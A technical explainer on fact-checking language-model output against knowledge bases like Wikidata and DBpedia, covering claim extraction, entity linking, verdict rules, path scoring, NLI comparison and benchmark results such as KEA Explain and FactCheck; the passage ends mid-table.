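To check the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903, the program finds her award statements, selects the one for the chemistry prize, and returns its date, 1911. It must read the prize and the date from the same statement. Curie's record also contains 1903, the date of her physics prize, so a program that only checks whether the chemistry prize and 1903 both appear somewhere in the record will accept the false claim.

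Other properties need other qualifiers. The tutorial's query for the release dates of nine *Star Wars* films returns 32 results, because each country has its own date. To check a claim about the American release, the program has to read the qualifier for the place. Vanderbilt Libraries Digital Lab's *Digital Education Resources* points out that the longer route also returns deprecated statements, which the direct links leave out. A checker that uses this route needs to filter them out.

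### Wikidata's vector database and server

Language models can often write a valid query in SPARQL, Wikidata's query language, but get the contents wrong. *Wikidata MCP*, a 2026 conference session by Wikimedia, attributes this to a poor grasp of how Wikidata organises its data. Models are especially unreliable with identifiers. A model may give the correct one for someone as famous as Curie (Q7186) but make one up for a minor politician. If no entry has the made-up identifier, the query returns nothing and the fact appears to be missing from Wikidata, but if another entry has it, the query returns facts about something unrelated.

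Wikimedia Deutschland offers two free services that let a model search for identifiers instead of recalling them. It announced one of them, the vector database, in *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* on 1 October 2025. Wikidata's *Vector Database* explains that a program writes out each item's name, description, alternative names and statements as text. An embedding model then converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The same process applies to properties. The text for "award received" (P166) includes the alternative name "winner of" and examples of real awards, so a search for "won a prize" has a good chance of finding that property.

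Each search combines a vector search with a keyword search, and each of these produces a ranked list of entries. An entry's combined score is the sum of 1/(60 + *rank*) over the lists in which it appears. An entry that comes first in both lists scores 2/61, or about 0.033, twice as much as one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other. The service returns the entries' identifiers and scores.

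For ambiguous names, Wikidata recommends fetching candidates by keyword first, because a sentence that mentions somebody is often mainly about something else. The candidates' vectors are then compared with the surrounding text. If a passage about radioactivity mentions "Curie", this should rank the physicist Pierre Curie well above the writer Ève Curie, but it may not separate him from Marie Curie.

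The database is still an alpha release. It covers the about 30 million Wikidata items that have at least one Wikipedia article. Its vectors come from a September 2024 copy of Wikidata, so the vector search can't find newer entries. For older entries, a program can still use the identifier to fetch the current statements from Wikidata itself.

The other service is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. Wikidata's *MCP* lists six tools.

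| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| search_items | Items that match a description, with identifiers |
| search_properties | Properties that match a description, with identifiers |
| get_statements | An item's statements as triples, without qualifiers, references or deprecated values |
| get_statement_values | One property's values for an item, with qualifiers, references and deprecated values |
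| get_instance_and_subclass_hierarchy | The classes an item belongs to |
| execute_sparql | The results of a query, ten rows unless the caller asks for more |

In the talk *Wikidata MCP*, the project's manager, Saadé (2025), says that one aim of the server is to reduce invented identifiers. The search tools help by giving the model existing identifiers to choose from. The model can still skip the search, however, so a careful checker would reject any identifier that no tool had returned.

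The checker can catch the error about Curie's prize with get_statement_values, which shows that she received the chemistry prize in 1911, but not with get_statements, which leaves out the year. According to its documentation on PyPI, a site for Python software, an earlier version had a tool that listed all of an item's statements with their qualifiers. A developer who replaces that tool with get_statements will lose the years without getting an error message.

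Saadé taught a workshop on fact-checking with these services on 20 January 2026. According to DataTalks.Club's *How to Reduce LLM Hallucinations with Wikidata*, participants first used a language model to verify claims through the server. They then built a small experimental pipeline in which a semantic search found Wikidata statements related to the claim, a language model only ranked them by relevance, and an NLI model compared them with the claim to give the verdict.

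In such a pipeline, the search replaces much of the linking and relation mapping, which makes the pipeline simpler to build, but each stage still has to pass on the right details. For the Curie claim, the search should find both of her Nobel Prizes, and the ranking should put the chemistry prize first. If the chemistry statement's text includes "point in time: 1911", the NLI model can detect the conflict. If it doesn't, the most likely result is "neutral", because a statement without a year neither confirms nor rules out 1903.

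### An earlier approach to relation matching

Before these services existed, researchers tried other ways to stop a model from inventing relations. In *FactGenius*, Gautam and Pop (2024) had a model choose relations from a list, then compared its choices with the real relation names. They tested the system on FactKG, a set of 108,000 English claims that other researchers had built from the 2015 version of DBpedia. Each claim is labeled supported or refuted and comes with the DBpedia entries it mentions.

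To check the claim that the asteroid 1097 Vicia has a mass of 4.1 kg, FactGenius collects every relation attached to the asteroid and to the value 4.1, and Meta's Llama 3 selects those that might help. Because the model sometimes misspells a relation or makes one up, the program keeps only real relations whose spelling is at least about 90% similar to one of the model's choices. In stage A, the program compares the choices for each entry only with that entry's own relations. If the model had listed "temperature" under 4.1 instead of under the asteroid, stage A would discard it, but stage B would recover it by pooling the choices for all entries. A classifier then uses the selected facts to judge the claim.

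| Method | Accuracy on FactKG |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, claim only | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 as classifier, with selected facts | 0.68 |
| Relations chosen by words shared with the claim | 0.78 |
| FactGenius with RoBERTa, stage A | 0.84 |
| FactGenius with RoBERTa, stage B | 0.87 |

Gautam and Pop trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on FactKG's claims. It scored 0.68 without any facts as input, well above the 0.51 that always answering "refuted" would score, so the selected facts account only for the rise from 0.68 to 0.87. These scores come from a reduced copy of DBpedia that contains only the relations FactKG needs. On the full copy, both stages scored 0.84, probably because RoBERTa accepts only 512 tokens (word pieces) and longer lists of facts get cut off.

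FactKG leaves out much of what a checker of model output has to do. It supplies the entries, so it doesn't test entity linking, and its claims are already separated from any surrounding text, so it doesn't test claim extraction.

### Negation, hedging and precision

A triple has no place for "not", so to check "Curie did not win the Nobel Prize in Literature", a program has to extract the positive version, look it up, and reverse the result. If it drops the "not", it will support false denials and contradict true ones. Negation is also hard for the models that give verdicts. FactGenius's best version scored 0.78 on FactKG's negated claims, compared with 0.89 on claims that need a single fact. Llama 3 scored 0.52 on the negated claims, close to chance.

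Extraction can also lose hedges. If a model writes "Curie may have met Einstein in 1909" and the extractor drops "may have", the checker will test a firmer claim than the one in the output. The simplest policy is to exclude hedged statements and count them separately. A stricter policy is to check them but keep the hedge in the record so that readers can see it. The stricter policy makes sense for medical answers, where a false suggestion can do harm even when hedged.

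A program has to compare dates and quantities at the right level of detail. Wikidata stores a precision with each date, so the program can tell a full date from a year. A claim that Curie was born in 1867 agrees with a stored date of 7 November 1867. If Wikidata stores only the year 1867, a claimed date of 7 November 1867 agrees with it, but the program can't confirm the day. When a claim gives a rounded quantity, the program should round the stored figure in the same way before comparing. If Wikidata gives a city's population as 1,863,000, a claim of "about 1.9 million" is right.

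Place names also vary in precision. NobelPrize.org gives Curie's place of death as Sallanches, a town in the French Alps, while Literary Bibliography gives Sancellemoz, a sanatorium nearby. A program that compares only the names would report a contradiction.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a checker extracts 95% of claims correctly, links the names correctly in 92%, and maps the relation correctly in 90%. If the errors are independent, all three steps succeed for 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90, or about 79%, of claims. The remaining 21% or so already contain an extraction, linking or mapping error before the checker looks at any evidence.

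Errors at different steps may not be independent. The share of claims that get through every step could be as high as 90% if the same difficult claims fail each time, or as low as 77% if no claim has more than one error. If the 92% is the success rate for a single name, a claim with two names, such as Curie and the prize, has both right only about 85% of the time, and the overall share falls to 72%.

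Not every badly prepared claim gets a wrong verdict. Many end up undecided, which lowers coverage, while the rest get verdicts based on the wrong facts. Because the final verdicts don't show which step failed, it is worth testing each step separately:

1. Draw passages at random from the tested model's answers and have two people write out the claims by hand. The sample should come from the answers, not from the extractor's output, because a claim that the extractor missed leaves no trace there.
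2. Run the extractor on the passages. Count the claims it missed, the claims that don't follow from the text, and those that lost a name, a date or a "not".
3. Give the linker the handwritten claims, so that extraction errors can't affect it. Record whether the right entry was among the candidates and whether the linker chose it. If the entry was missing, the search needs work. If it was there and the linker chose another, the fault lies in the selection.
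4. Give the relation mapper the handwritten claims with the correct entries. Check the property, its direction and any qualifiers.
5. Run all the steps together and compare the result with the product of the separate rates. A higher result means that the errors tend to fall on the same claims.

The people who label the sample also need practice. When Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators first marked which sentences contained a factual claim, their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.72.

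Two hundred claims are enough to find a weak step but not to rank similar tools. If a linker gets 92% of 200 claims right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so another linker that scores 94% on the same claims may be no better.

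## Fetching evidence and reaching a verdict

After matching a claim's names and relation to the knowledge base, a program must find the relevant facts and decide what they imply about the claim. The simplest checkers look up the exact fact. Others score how closely the knowledge base connects the two things in the claim, turn stored facts into sentences for a language model to compare with the claim, or treat the whole text and the knowledge base as graphs and compare them. These methods differ most in how they handle claims that have no matching fact in the knowledge base.

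### Looking up the exact fact

A direct lookup can confirm that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but deciding what to do when no stored value matches is harder.

Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, compare two ways of treating a missing fact. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, which works for a company's list of employees or a university's list of students, where somebody has to register every case. The open-world assumption treats it as unknown, which suits most large knowledge bases better. If a knowledge base doesn't list Curie as an Australian citizen, a program checking whether she was one returns "no" under the first assumption and "unknown" under the second.

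Neither assumption works well on its own. The survey's example record for Curie includes her Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry, so a closed-world checker would reject the true claim that she won both. A strict open-world checker could support claims but never contradict them, because the fact that would make a claim true could be missing from the knowledge base.

To contradict a claim, a checker needs to know how many right values a relation can have.

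| Relation | Right values | If only a different value is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth, place of birth, date of death | One | Contradicted |
| Head of government, chief executive | Usually one at a time | Contradicted only if both values apply to the same period |
| Child, citizenship, award received | Any number | Undecided, unless the list is complete |

If Curie's record lists her daughter Irène, that doesn't contradict the claim that Ève was also her daughter. Wikidata's editors mark many properties that should normally have a single value. A program can start from that list when deciding whether a different value contradicts a claim, although some of these properties have exceptions.

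Even for a relation with one right value, two different entries can both be correct. A stored birthplace of Warsaw is consistent with both "Curie was born in Poland" and "Curie was born in the Russian Empire", which ruled Warsaw in 1867. Before it reports a contradiction, the program has to check whether one place contains the other, and whether it did so at the time of the birth.

A complete list can also refute claims. Razniewski and colleagues call a knowledge base complete for a query if it returns everything that a knowledge base containing every true fact would return. Recall is the share of those answers that it returns. Their survey's example record lists Curie's citizenship as Polish but omits Russian and French, so its recall for that query is one third.

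Editors can record that a list is complete, or a program can estimate whether it is. For example, if a reliable text gives the number of winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics as 218 and the knowledge base lists 218, a claim that somebody else won is false. For some relations, nobody can say what a complete list would contain. Albert Einstein's hobbies included playing the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks should also count as a hobby.

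Put together, these rules give a procedure for direct lookup:

1. Fetch every value stored for the subject and relation, with its qualifiers, and drop the deprecated ones.
2. If a value and its qualifiers match the claim, the verdict is supported.
3. If none matches but the relation allows only one value for the period in question, and the knowledge base has one that can't be true together with the claim, the verdict is contradicted.
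4. If none matches and the list is known to be complete, the verdict is also contradicted.
5. In all other cases, the verdict is undecided.

The verdict on the false claim that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 depends on step 4. Wikidata dates her chemistry prize to 1911, but a person can win the same prize twice, as Frederick Sanger did with the chemistry prize in 1958 and 1980. The 1911 award therefore rules out one in 1903 only if Wikidata lists all of Curie's Nobel Prizes. A program can confirm that it does by comparing Wikidata with the full list of winners on NobelPrize.org. The checker can then mark the claim as contradicted and show the reader the 1911 qualifier as evidence. If the claim concerned a local award with no public list of winners, the same mismatch would leave it undecided.

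### Counting missing facts as hallucinations

Some measures skip these rules and count anything missing from the knowledge base as a hallucination. One is in a biomedical benchmark, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026), which put 150 questions to five language models and used five knowledge graphs, including the drug database DrugBank, as the reference. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of answers that contain at least one *c* that is not in the graph. The paper does not define *c* or explain how to decide whether the graph contains it. If *c* is a claim, the formula makes the closed-world assumption.

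A measure that counts an answer as hallucinated if any of its claims is missing from the graph penalises long answers most. Suppose every claim a model makes is true and the graph contains 90% of them, with the gaps falling at random. An answer with five claims then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of counting as hallucinated, and an answer with ten claims has a 65% chance.

If *c* is instead a single entity, such as a drug, the formula misses errors, because an answer that names the wrong drug would pass as long as that drug appears somewhere in the graph. The published results may include such missed errors. When GPT-5.1 answered without access to the graphs, about 84% of its answers matched the reference exactly, but only 7% counted as hallucinated. At least 9% neither matched nor counted as hallucinated, although some of these may have been incomplete rather than wrong.

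The published rates range from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text. Three experts also coded hallucinations by hand, and it is unclear whether the rates come from their judgements or from the formula. If they come from the experts' judgements, the problems with the formula don't affect the rates.

Sarabadani and colleagues conclude that access to the graphs reduces hallucination. The formula can't test this fairly, because an answer retrieved from a graph consists almost entirely of things in the graph, even if the query was wrong. BioGPT's queries returned the same result as the reference query only 63% of the time. A fairer comparison would apply the verdict rules to answers produced with and without graph access, and report the undecided claims separately.

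### Scoring the path between two things

Direct lookup finds nothing when the knowledge base lacks the exact fact, but related facts may still make the claim more or less plausible. The 2015 method of Ciampaglia and colleagues scores a claim by the best path between its subject and object. A path's score is

1 / (1 + log *k*₁ + log *k*₂ + … )

where *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the degrees of the nodes in between, meaning the number of facts in which each appears. The claim gets the score of its highest-scoring path. The table uses natural logarithms.

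| Path between subject and object | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct link | 1 |
| One intermediate node of degree 10 | 0.30 |
| Two intermediate nodes of degree 10 | 0.18 |
| One intermediate node of degree 100,000 | 0.08 |

The logarithms penalise paths through very general nodes. Two people who belonged to the same ten-member research group probably have something to do with each other, while two people who lived in the United States may not. In the paper's example, the best path for the false statement that Barack Obama is a Muslim runs through general nodes such as Canada, so the statement gets a low score.

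To test the method, the team combined subjects and objects from four areas in every possible way, which produced true statements such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" and many false ones such as "Rome is the capital of India". They removed the direct links for the true statements so that the program couldn't look them up. A true statement scored higher than a false one 95% of the time for film directors and national capitals, 98% for the spouses of US presidents and 100% for US state capitals. The figure for state capitals comes from *Correction* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015), published four months after the original paper, which gave 61%.

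These percentages are less impressive for checking single claims. The test had 187 countries, so each country had one right capital and 186 wrong ones. If about 5% of the wrong ones outscore the right one, about nine wrong cities rank above the right capital for each country. The method also did much worse on statements from Wikipedia's text about people's degrees and institutions. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.17 for degrees and 0.09 for institutions, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

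The score's main weakness is that it ignores the relation in the claim. The team built the graph without the names of the relations, keeping only the links. Marie and Pierre Curie were married, so the graph links them directly, and the false claim that Marie was Pierre's daughter gets the maximum score of 1. Similarly, "Milan is the capital of Italy" scores 1 if the graph links Milan to Italy as the country it is in. The test on capitals couldn't expose this problem because every wrong answer was the capital of some other country.

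Knowledge Stream, a later method from Shiralkar and colleagues, combines several short paths instead of relying on one. It also measures how similar two relations are by how often they occur together in the graph, so a path made of relations similar to the claimed one can count for more. This should help to distinguish "capital of" from "has an airline based in", but it may not distinguish "wife" from "daughter", because family relations occur together so often.

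A low score doesn't contradict a claim either. It means that the graph has no short, specific path, as you would expect for a false claim, but also for a true claim about somebody whose entry contains little information. Path scores are therefore more useful for choosing which undecided claims a person should check first than for giving verdicts. FAITH, the medical checker, also scores paths, but with a different formula.

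### How many paths are good evidence

Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025), in *MultiHal*, show how much irrelevant material a search for paths can return. They took more than 31,000 questions with known answers from seven existing benchmarks. The linking tool Falcon 2.0 proposed Wikidata entries for each question and its answer, and a program searched Wikidata for paths of one or two facts connecting them. It found about 140,000 paths, and the team kept 25,905, fewer than one in five.

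When a question had more than ten paths, GPT-4o mini chose the ten most relevant. It did this twice, with the paths in a different order, and the team kept the paths it chose both times. If it could not return enough valid paths in three attempts, the program filled the remaining places at random. The model then rated each path from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (directly answers the question), and the team kept only those rated 4 or 5.

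The limit of ten may have excluded some good evidence, so the result doesn't mean that four fifths of the paths were noise. The number of questions is more informative, since only 7,095, fewer than a quarter of the original set, had at least one path that the team kept.

A path can also be rated highly without proving the answer. Under the rating instructions, a path gets a 4 if it lets somebody answer the question "implicitly". In one of the paper's examples, the question is what country Barack Obama was born in, and the path gives his country of citizenship as the United States. That leads to the right answer, but many American citizens were born elsewhere. In another, the question is whether tap water is safe to drink, and the path shows only that tap water is a kind of liquid water, which people use for drinking.

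The MultiHal team also had the advantage of knowing the right answer, so it could look for paths that led to it. A checker has only the claim, which may be false. If it searched in the same way for evidence that Obama was born in Kenya, it would find a short path from Obama to Kenya through his Kenyan father.

The team then gave the paths to three language models along with the questions. The models' answers became more similar to the reference answers, by about 0.12 to 0.36 on a scale where identical answers score 1. The 2026 conference version of *MultiHal* also reports gains of 0.16 to 0.36 on a natural language inference (NLI) measure and 0.29 to 0.42 on a measure of hallucination. Since each path leads to the right answer, these results show that models can use good evidence when given it, but not whether they can find it or reject a false claim.

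Wikidata paths didn't help in some subjects. On a set of medical research questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's similarity score fell from 0.65 to 0.17 when the model received them. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the reference answers are long and the model was told to give short ones. Lavrinovics and colleagues suggest using a medical graph such as PrimeKG for these questions.

Searching for paths is also slow. It took 624 hours on Wikidata's public query service, or an average of more than a minute per question. Filtering and rating the paths took 36 hours and cost about $30. A direct lookup needs only one short query, so it makes sense to try that first and search for paths only when it fails.

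### Comparing facts and claims as sentences

A program can write the stored facts out as sentences and have an NLI model compare them with the claim, instead of applying fixed rules to triples. For Curie's prize, the stored statement becomes "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". The model's three possible outputs correspond to the three verdicts.

This method handles varied wording better. It doesn't need a rule mapping "was awarded", "won" and "received" to the same property, and it can use a description or a chain of two facts as easily as a single triple. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes a system called FactAlign that combines both approaches when checking a text against a source document. FactAlign matches each triple from the text to the most similar triple from the document, then uses an NLI model to separate claims that distort the document (contradicted)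 from claims that merely add to it (undecided). But it has to compare every triple in the text with every triple in the source, which takes a lot of computation when the source is large.

NLI models don't necessarily follow the open-world assumption. Many were trained partly on pairs of image captions, where both sentences are assumed to describe the same scene and differing details usually conflict. Such a model may label "Marie Curie's child was Irène" as contradicting "Marie Curie's child was Ève", or her 1911 chemistry prize as contradicting the true claim that she won the physics prize in 1903.

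These mistakes add up when a checker compares a claim with many facts. Suppose that an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of comparisons, and that the checker rejects a claim after a single contradiction. A true claim that it compares with 20 stored facts then has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of rejection, if the mistakes are independent. Three precautions reduce the risk:

- Compare the claim only with facts that have the same subject and a similar relation.
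- If one fact clearly supports the claim and another seems to contradict it, check whether the second concerns a different event before giving a verdict.
- Accept a contradiction only if the relation has one right value for the period or the list is complete.

A large language model can do the comparison instead, and its instructions can include these rules. But it may answer from memory and ignore the evidence. Lavrinovics and colleagues point out that the facts in a prompt can conflict with what a model has already learned, and that it is hard to see how the model uses them. A developer can test for this by altering some of the evidence, for example by changing the year of Curie's chemistry prize to 1912, and checking whether the verdicts follow the altered record. If the model still supports a claim of 1911, it is relying on its memory. Its verdicts may often be right, but they no longer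 show what the knowledge base contains. The choice of model affects both accuracy and cost.

### Comparing whole graphs

Haskins and Adams built KEA Explain to compare all the claims in a text at once. A language model first converts the text into a graph of triples. A linking tool finds the matching Wikidata entries, and the program fetches the relations between them. It also fetches short descriptions from Wikidata and Wikipedia, which the language model converts into more triples, so part of the reference graph comes from free text.

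For each triple in the text, the program keeps only the most similar triple from the reference graph. It then groups labels with similar meanings, so that "Paris" and "capital of France" count as the same. Finally, it measures the similarity of the two graphs with a Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which counts the labels they share, first alone and then together with the labels of neighboring nodes.

The paper's worked example has two small graphs. Both list Paris as France's capital, but one lists the euro as its currency and the other the franc. Each relation counts as a node, so each graph has five nodes. In round 0, the program compares the two graphs' original labels. In every later round, it replaces each node's label with one that combines the node's current label with those of its neighbours, then compares the graphs again.

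| Round | Nodes that match | Shared labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | France, capital, Paris, currency | 4 |
| 1 | France, capital, Paris | 3 |
| 2 | capital, Paris | 2 |

"Currency" stops matching in round 1 because it is next to "euro" in one graph and "franc" in the other. France stops matching in round 2 because one of its neighbours, "currency", now has a different label in each graph. The matches total 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. A graph compared with itself would score 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, so the similarity is 9/√(15 × 15), or 0.6.

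KEA Explain itself runs five rounds. If links count in both directions, round 3 adds one match and rounds 4 and 5 add none, so the similarity is 10 out of 30, or 0.33. The program flags a text as a hallucination if the similarity is below a threshold, which was 0.30 in the test with Wikidata. The example text, with one right fact and one wrong one, would therefore pass.

Grouping similar labels can also hide errors. The program treats two labels as the same if a language model represents them with similar enough vectors, and years such as 1934 and 1935 may well meet that condition. If they do, the program would merge the wrong year for Curie's death with the right one before the comparison began.

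### KEA Explain's results

In the test with Wikidata, false alarms were much more common than missed errors. Haskins and Adams ran KEA Explain on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, 73% of which contained an error. It caught 98.4% of the sentences with errors (recall), but only 73.4% of the sentences it flagged had one (precision). Its F1 score was 0.841, compared with 0.879 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.886 for AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether two texts agree.

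A program that flagged every sentence would have had an F1 score of 0.844 on the same data, slightly higher than KEA Explain's. Its balanced accuracy would have been exactly 0.5. KEA Explain's was 0.523, which implies that it passed only about 6% of the accurate sentences. Haskins and Adams also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on this same data, so the score would probably be lower on new texts.

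They attribute the false alarms mainly to people and things that are missing from Wikidata or hard to find there. The method cannot return a verdict of "undecided". If Wikidata has no record of Curie's move to Paris, the program pairs that claim with the nearest fact it can find, and the poor match lowers the similarity. A missing fact therefore has much the same effect as a contradiction, as it would under the closed-world assumption.

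KEA Explain did better when it compared news summaries with the articles they came from. Its balanced accuracy was 0.761 on one set and 0.711 on another, while the best version of GraphEval scored 0.792 and 0.781. An article usually covers everything an accurate summary mentions, so missing facts cause fewer false alarms. Even so, only 27.6% of the summaries KEA Explain flagged in the first set were inconsistent.

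The best threshold also varied widely. It was 0.15 on one set of summaries, 0.50 on the other and 0.30 on the biographies. A peer reviewer objected that users would probably have to find a new threshold for each kind of text. Haskins and Adams agreed, and suggested setting aside some labelled examples from the new subject to find it. That is reasonable, but it means somebody has to check a sample by hand before the system can start.

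The same reviewer questioned how long it takes to build a reference graph with live Wikidata queries, especially for uses that need an immediate answer. The authors accepted this too and added it to the paper's limitations. Keeping a local copy of Wikidata would speed up the queries, but the language model would still have to convert the text and the descriptions into triples.

The reviewer pointed out that the program always keeps the nearest stored triple, even if nothing relevant exists, and proposed a minimum similarity. Haskins and Adams replied that weak matches add very little to the kernel's score, and that having no minimum helps the program catch more errors. But the program flags a text when its score is low, so their reply also helps explain why it flags so many accurate sentences. A minimum similarity would help if the program then treated claims without a good match as undecided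 and left them out of the comparison.

### Contrastive explanations

When KEA Explain flags a text, it also explains what the text should have said. It looks for pairs of triples that agree on two parts and differ on the third, such as (France, capital, Rome) in the text and (France, capital, Paris) in the reference. It lists the changes that would correct the text, here removing Rome and adding Paris, and GPT-4o-mini turns the list into a short explanation. In one published example, a summary of a news article stated that the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his neck, and the explanation pointed out that he broke his wrist when he punched a locker.

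Haskins and Adams evaluated explanations for 20 flawed news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.85 for the summaries with the most serious errors and 3.15 for those with the mildest, probably because a subtle error leaves fewer conflicting triples to point to. The test compared summaries with their source articles, so it doesn't show how good the explanations are when the evidence comes from Wikidata.

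A reviewer suggested that the system's value might lie more in these explanations than in detecting errors. The paper's title then changed from "Detecting and Explaining LLM Hallucinations" to "Explaining LLM Hallucinations", a change the detection results support.

Other checkers could use the same search for conflicting pairs without the kernel, and a pair that differs in one part would show the reader both the error and its correction. They would need to add the rule about how many correct values a relation can have. For example, (Marie Curie, child, Irène) and (Marie Curie, child, Ève) differ only in the third part, but both are correct. Without the rule, the program would suggest replacing one daughter with the other.

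## Choosing the checking model and pairing it with the knowledge base

A checking model can do up to four jobs: extract claims from a text, link the names in them to knowledge base entries, compare each claim with the stored facts, and decide how the comparison affects the verdict. One model can do all four, but the jobs have different requirements.

An extractor has to preserve the text's mistakes. If the text says that Marie Curie died in 1935, a model that learned the correct year in training may write 1934 in the extracted claim, and the checker will then support a statement that the text never made. Background knowledge helps a linker work out which Curie a passage about radioactivity means, but it can only interfere when a model compares a claim with a record. That model has to apply rules such as the open-world assumption and answer "undecided" when the record has no relevant fact,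 even if it learned the answer in training.

A developer can therefore use different models for different jobs, or ordinary code for jobs that don't need a language model, such as comparing two dates.

### Models that ignore the record

The checking model's verdict looks the same whether it comes from the model's memory or from the record. That memory is least reliable where a lookup is most useful, such as on little-known people and recent changes.

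In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do something similar when they grade answers. They replaced the reference answers to questions from four datasets with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade against the altered references. The models should have passed answers that matched the altered reference and failed the originally correct ones. Guessing would score 50%. Scores dropped most on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

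| Grading model | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the altered reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The most common failure was to reject an answer that agreed with the altered reference. When the team used a model's own wrong answer as the altered reference, the drop almost disappeared, so the models could do the task and failed only when the reference conflicted with their own answers. The drop was larger when the altered reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller when the question was about a fast-changing fact rather than a stable one.

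Wrong values in a knowledge base are often plausible, such as a birth year that is off by one. In the experiment, plausible replacements did less damage than random ones, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ. With random replacements, it lost 49 points. A more direct instruction reduced that loss to 34 points, but asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 66.

GPT-5, the newest model in the test, lost less than three points on every dataset. This suggests that the problem is shrinking, though the study tested answer grading, not fact-checking. A developer should still test each new checking model rather than rely on its size, because in some model families the larger version ignored the reference more often.

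### Testing whether verdicts follow the record

The same design works for a knowledge base. The tester pairs a true and a false claim with the real record, an altered one, and one with the relevant field removed. For the year of Curie's death, the right verdicts are:

| Year of death in the record | Claim: died in 1934 | Claim: died in 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 (real) | Supported | Contradicted |
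| 1935 (altered) | Contradicted | Supported |
| None | Undecided | Undecided |

A model that relies on memory will return the first row's verdicts in all three rows. The test should include famous subjects, because a model can't recall facts it never learned, and almost any model would appear to follow the knowledge base if the sample contained only obscure people.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims from fact-checking organisations, after replacing the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims. The models still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims. The paper doesn't count all of these as errors, since a model may have remembered the right answer. In a knowledge-base checker they should all count as errors, because the supplied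 evidence can't have justified them.

### Larger models and trained small ones

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the models the right evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. A 9-billion-parameter model reached the correct verdict on 186 of the 300 claims, compared with 156 for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Asking the smaller model five times per claim, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its total only slightly, to 196.

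A small model trained for the task can do better than a general one. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) tested several methods on FactKG, the set of DBpedia claims that FactGenius also used. On a sample of 300 claims, GPT-4o-mini judged 71.7% correctly from memory and 84.3% when given the DBpedia triples around the entries in each claim. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 74.7% to 84.0%. The prompts that included the triples also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may account for part of the gain. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 92.7% on the full test set after training on FactKG's 86,367 training claims.

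BERT's score depends on the training and test claims resembling each other, so it would probably be lower on chatbot answers. Selecting the evidence also matters for a model this small, because the triples for half of the test claims didn't fit into BERT's input. When Upadhyay and colleagues trained it on only 9,645 claims, it scored 52.7% if the program cut off long inputs, and 78.9% if GPT-4.1-mini first picked the ten most relevant triples. Picking triples by the words they shared with the claim gave 77.5%, so this simpler filter achieved nearly all of the improvement.

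### The FactCheck benchmark

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) is a larger comparison of judging from memory and judging from web evidence. Its benchmark, FactCheck, contains 13,530 triples: 2,800 from FactBench, 1,386 from YAGO and 9,344 from DBpedia. FactBench mixes true facts with altered ones, and 54% of its facts are true. Human annotators judged 99% of the YAGO sample and 85% of the DBpedia sample to be true.

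The team tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged every fact from memory, first in reply to a plain question and then in a stricter answer format, with and without worked examples.

For the runs with web evidence, a program rewrote the triple as a sentence and generated up to ten questions about it. It sent the sentence and the three best questions to Google and collected up to 100 pages for each. It then removed pages from the knowledge graph's source, such as Wikipedia when the fact came from DBpedia, and gave the model passages from the ten most relevant remaining pages. Finally, the four open models voted, and another model broke ties.

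Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for true facts, then for false facts. GPT-4o mini broke the ties in the last column.

| Dataset and method | Gemma2 | Llama3.1 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, plain question | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
| FactBench, with examples | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
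| FactBench, web evidence | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| YAGO, plain question | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.71 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.42 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.61 / 0.02 |
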